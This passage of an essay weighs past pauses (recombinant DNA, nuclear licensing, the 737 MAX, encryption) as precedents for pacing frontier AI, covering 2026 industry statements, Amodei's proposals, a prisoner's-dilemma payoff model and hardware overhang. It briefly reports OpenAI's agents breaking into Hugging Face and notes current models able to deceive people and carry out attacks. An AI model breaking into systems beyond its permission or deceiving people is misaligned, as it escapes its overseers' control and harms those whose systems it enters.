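By July 2026, some leaders of AI laboratories were among those asking for more time. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was signed by 1,171 people from frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to stop. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea and Meta declined to comment.

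Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not deceive people or carry out attacks. He compares studying them for those dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in instructive ways, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

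In the simple model of a pause, Amodei claims that q, the chance that the time gained reveals or removes the danger, was close to zero in 2023 and has since risen. He is probably right about research on how models misbehave. But the 2023 signatories also wanted auditors, new regulators and a register of large computing clusters, none of which required a more dangerous model to study. The biologists of 1974 and 1975 wrote containment rules with almost no evidence about the hazard. Amodei's own first step, putting evaluators inside companies, could have started three years earlier.

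In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the same month that his company, Anthropic, delayed its next pretraining run. The two positions are compatible because he objects to stopping the whole field, while Anthropic stopped one activity. Most of the earlier pauses were also narrow. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi criticizes him from a more cautious position, complaining that Amodei asserts without argument that careful practice can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic makes everyone else race harder by trying to lead the race in order to set a good example.

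Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's September essay, but governments did not. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins" and that Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. On his view, each company can hold back what it judges unsafe, which is roughly how the industry already worked when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

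### The argument for a pause, premise by premise

Put as premises, the historical argument runs:

1. People have paused dangerous technologies before.
2. Those pauses were survivable: the field, and the people who stopped, came through them.
3. The pauses made the technologies safer.
4. Frontier AI resembles those technologies in the ways that made the other premises true.

Therefore people can pause frontier AI, and it would be worth doing.

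The first premise is true, but the pauses were partial. Biologists deferred two types of experiment, and the NRC withheld only new licences. The 2023 proposal was also partial, since it would have left every existing model in use and applied to the few companies able to train a larger one. The 2025 statement on superintelligence has fewer precedents because it calls for a worldwide prohibition with no end date, to be lifted only on a condition that depends partly on public opinion.

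Some activities recovered after a pause and others did not. Genetic engineering flourished after 1976, and the 737 MAX returned to passenger service. The six nuclear projects waiting for construction permits in 1979 never went ahead, and UPS's MD-11s never returned to service, though weak demand had much to do with both. Demand for frontier AI is strong, so a paused developer is more likely to lose its place to a competitor than to abandon its work.

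The third premise holds best for aircraft, where engineers could find and replace a faulty part. It holds less well for the research pauses and the European halt, which led mainly to new procedures. If a pause is meant to establish that a future AI model will not turn against its developers, there is no faulty part to replace.

Advocates seldom spell out the fourth premise, and most of the objections are attacks on it.

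### Biologists who knew one another

Vermeer thinks the 1974 moratorium succeeded partly because recombinant DNA researchers were a small community with shared norms, arguing about a narrow technical question. He contrasts it with heritable genome editing. In 2015, after the development of CRISPR-Cas9, a far more precise editing tool, some biologists called for a halt to its use on human embryos that would become babies. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had used it on such embryos anyway, against his country's regulations. Other researchers had known and not stopped him. When scientists called for a moratorium again in 2019, many leading colleagues opposed it. By then more money was at stake, more people had a say, and much of the disagreement was ethical.

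AI companies look more like the second group. In 2024, Vermeer judged that an AI moratorium was unlikely to succeed without consensus on the risks, but said an incident that made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risk might change that.

An incident somewhat like that one happened in July 2026, and within weeks senior staff at rival companies had signed the same statement. The best reply to Vermeer is that the consensus he found missing has begun to form. Groundings also hold without any particular ethos shared by airlines and aircraft makers, because a regulator enforces them. But signing a statement requires little sacrifice, whereas the scientists who signed the Berg letter gave up experiments of their own.

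Consensus can also break down. Around 1979 US security officials and academics agreed on a limited government review of research on encryption, the techniques that keep messages secret. The agreement fell apart over the next two decades as banks and online shops came to need strong encryption and companies felt shut out of the decisions. By about 2000 the government had dropped most of its export restrictions. Those restrictions had encouraged the use of deliberately weak codes, which left security holes that people were still finding in 2023. Commercial interests weakened this consensus only after it had formed, whereas in AI they were present from the start.

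### Rivals who keep going

The usual form of this objection is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among AI's leaders that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no laboratory can afford one alone. Suppose the payoffs to one company are:

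| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 4 | 1 |

Continuing pays better in both columns, so both companies continue and get 1 each instead of 3.

The Future of Life Institute replies that nobody wins by building a system that nobody can control. If a company that races ahead alone runs a serious risk of a disaster that would hurt it too, the 4 in the table is too high. With a payoff of 2 instead, a company does best to pause if its rival pauses and continue if its rival continues. Pausing is then worth 3r and continuing is worth 2r + (1 − r), where r is the probability that the rival pauses, so pausing is better when r is above one half.

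On those numbers, a company needs to be only fairly confident about its rival, and inspection can raise r. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a related reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, that the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. But someone who thinks the danger is small will leave the 4 unchanged, and no amount of inspection will make pausing worthwhile for that person, so much of the disagreement about rivals comes from disagreement about the size of the risk.

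The institute also argued in 2023 that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That may still hold for China, but it does not apply to rivals at home, since Amodei puts the leading American companies only a few months apart. He would protect the lead over China by restricting its access to advanced chips while the democracies slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But this would give Chinese officials reason to see the slowdown as part of an effort to hold their country back, and so less reason to join it.

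### The cost of waiting

Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he thinks a delay would harm people, even if nobody can identify them. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Korzekwa gives an example where people can at least estimate the number of lives lost to delay. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Nobody ran one for a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several that were tested by slower methods. He also blames safety rules for a tenfold rise in the cost of building American reactors, but they were probably only part of the cause, because high interest rates and delays in the 1970s also contributed.

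Supporters of a pause can answer that people would keep the AI they already have. A halt to larger training runs would postpone the additional benefits of the next model, much as the NRC's halt delayed new plants while existing ones kept producing electricity. That reduces c, the monthly loss from pausing in the simple model, but not to zero. Past pauses are little help in estimating c, because nobody expected a new reactor or airliner to cure most diseases or to endanger everyone.

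### A jump when the pause ends

During a pause on training larger models, chips would keep improving. When the pause ended, developers could use all of that improvement at once, and capabilities might advance too fast for safety work to keep up. People in the field call this a hardware overhang. In a discussion of *Against argument from overhang risk*, one commenter imagines a three-year pause spanning three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last. A billion dollars would then buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much computing power as before the pause.

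In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the research group AI Impacts looked for comparable jumps in the history of other technologies and found none. In a discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, the closest examples were land speed records, where progress caught up for a while, and the US navy between the world wars.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a technology can advance suddenly after a pause only if something it depends on keeps improving in the meantime. Few paused technologies had an input like chips, which companies would keep improving for their many other customers. Some evidence suggests that restrictions also slow progress in the inputs. Korzekwa notes that reactors stopped getting cheaper after about 1970, partly because companies were building fewer and so learning less. A long worldwide pause might similarly reduce investment in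 AI chips, though a pause of a few months would hardly affect it.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* identifies two questions that matter more than the precedents: whether a laboratory that resumes will catch up with the old trend or merely continue at the old rate, and whether the limits disappear suddenly or gradually. The group expects something in between on the first question. Policymakers can choose the answer to the second. A 64-fold increase is six doublings, so a regulator who let the permitted size of a training run double every six months would spread the increase over three years. The NRC's low-power licences worked in a similar way. This approach would require a regulator to still be in charge after the pause ended, so it would not be possible if the pause collapsed because one country withdrew.

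### Which pauses people remember

Asilomar is famous because scientists agreed to the pause and then ended it. Proposals that fail leave little trace, and pauses that never end come to be called bans, so the famous cases leave out failures. Suppose people seriously propose 100 pauses, 20 are adopted, and 12 of those end in good order. A historian who studied only those 12 would find nothing but success, although a new proposal would have only a 12 percent chance of joining them. The famous cases also leave out some successes, because some restraint is quiet. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a model from its own staff and told the public afterwards.

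Surveys can reduce this problem or reproduce it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others, so by definition it leaves out cases where restraint failed. The first three it studied in depth were solar geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. Korzekwa concludes from them that social norms can be strong enough to stop valuable technologies, especially when regulation backs them up. Scientists have particular influence early on. After the climate scientist Paul Crutzen broke a taboo by publishing on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

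The project chose its cases by their outcome, so it cannot show how often people hold back. But one counterexample would refute the claim that people always build a profitable technology, and the project has several candidates. Korzekwa mainly doubts that the cases qualify, since the benefits of more nuclear power or faster vaccines would have gone mostly to the public, and it is unclear that any company was giving up much. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep much of the value they create.

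He also worries that the lesson may not carry over to AI. The harm from nuclear waste grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants, so a norm that prevents most of them prevents most of the harm. If a single AI system could endanger the world, restraint that worked as well as it has for nuclear power would not be enough.

Vermeer chose four technologies (nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering) because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI and because they differ from one another. His sample therefore favors well-known cases too, but it includes governance that failed. He found that rules lasted while the people affected agreed on the norms behind them, and that governments controlled physical things such as uranium far better than knowledge or software. Only genetic engineering gave him moratoria to study. The recombinant DNA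 moratorium, which campaigners for an AI pause usually cite, held, but later calls to keep edited embryos from becoming babies did not prevent such births.
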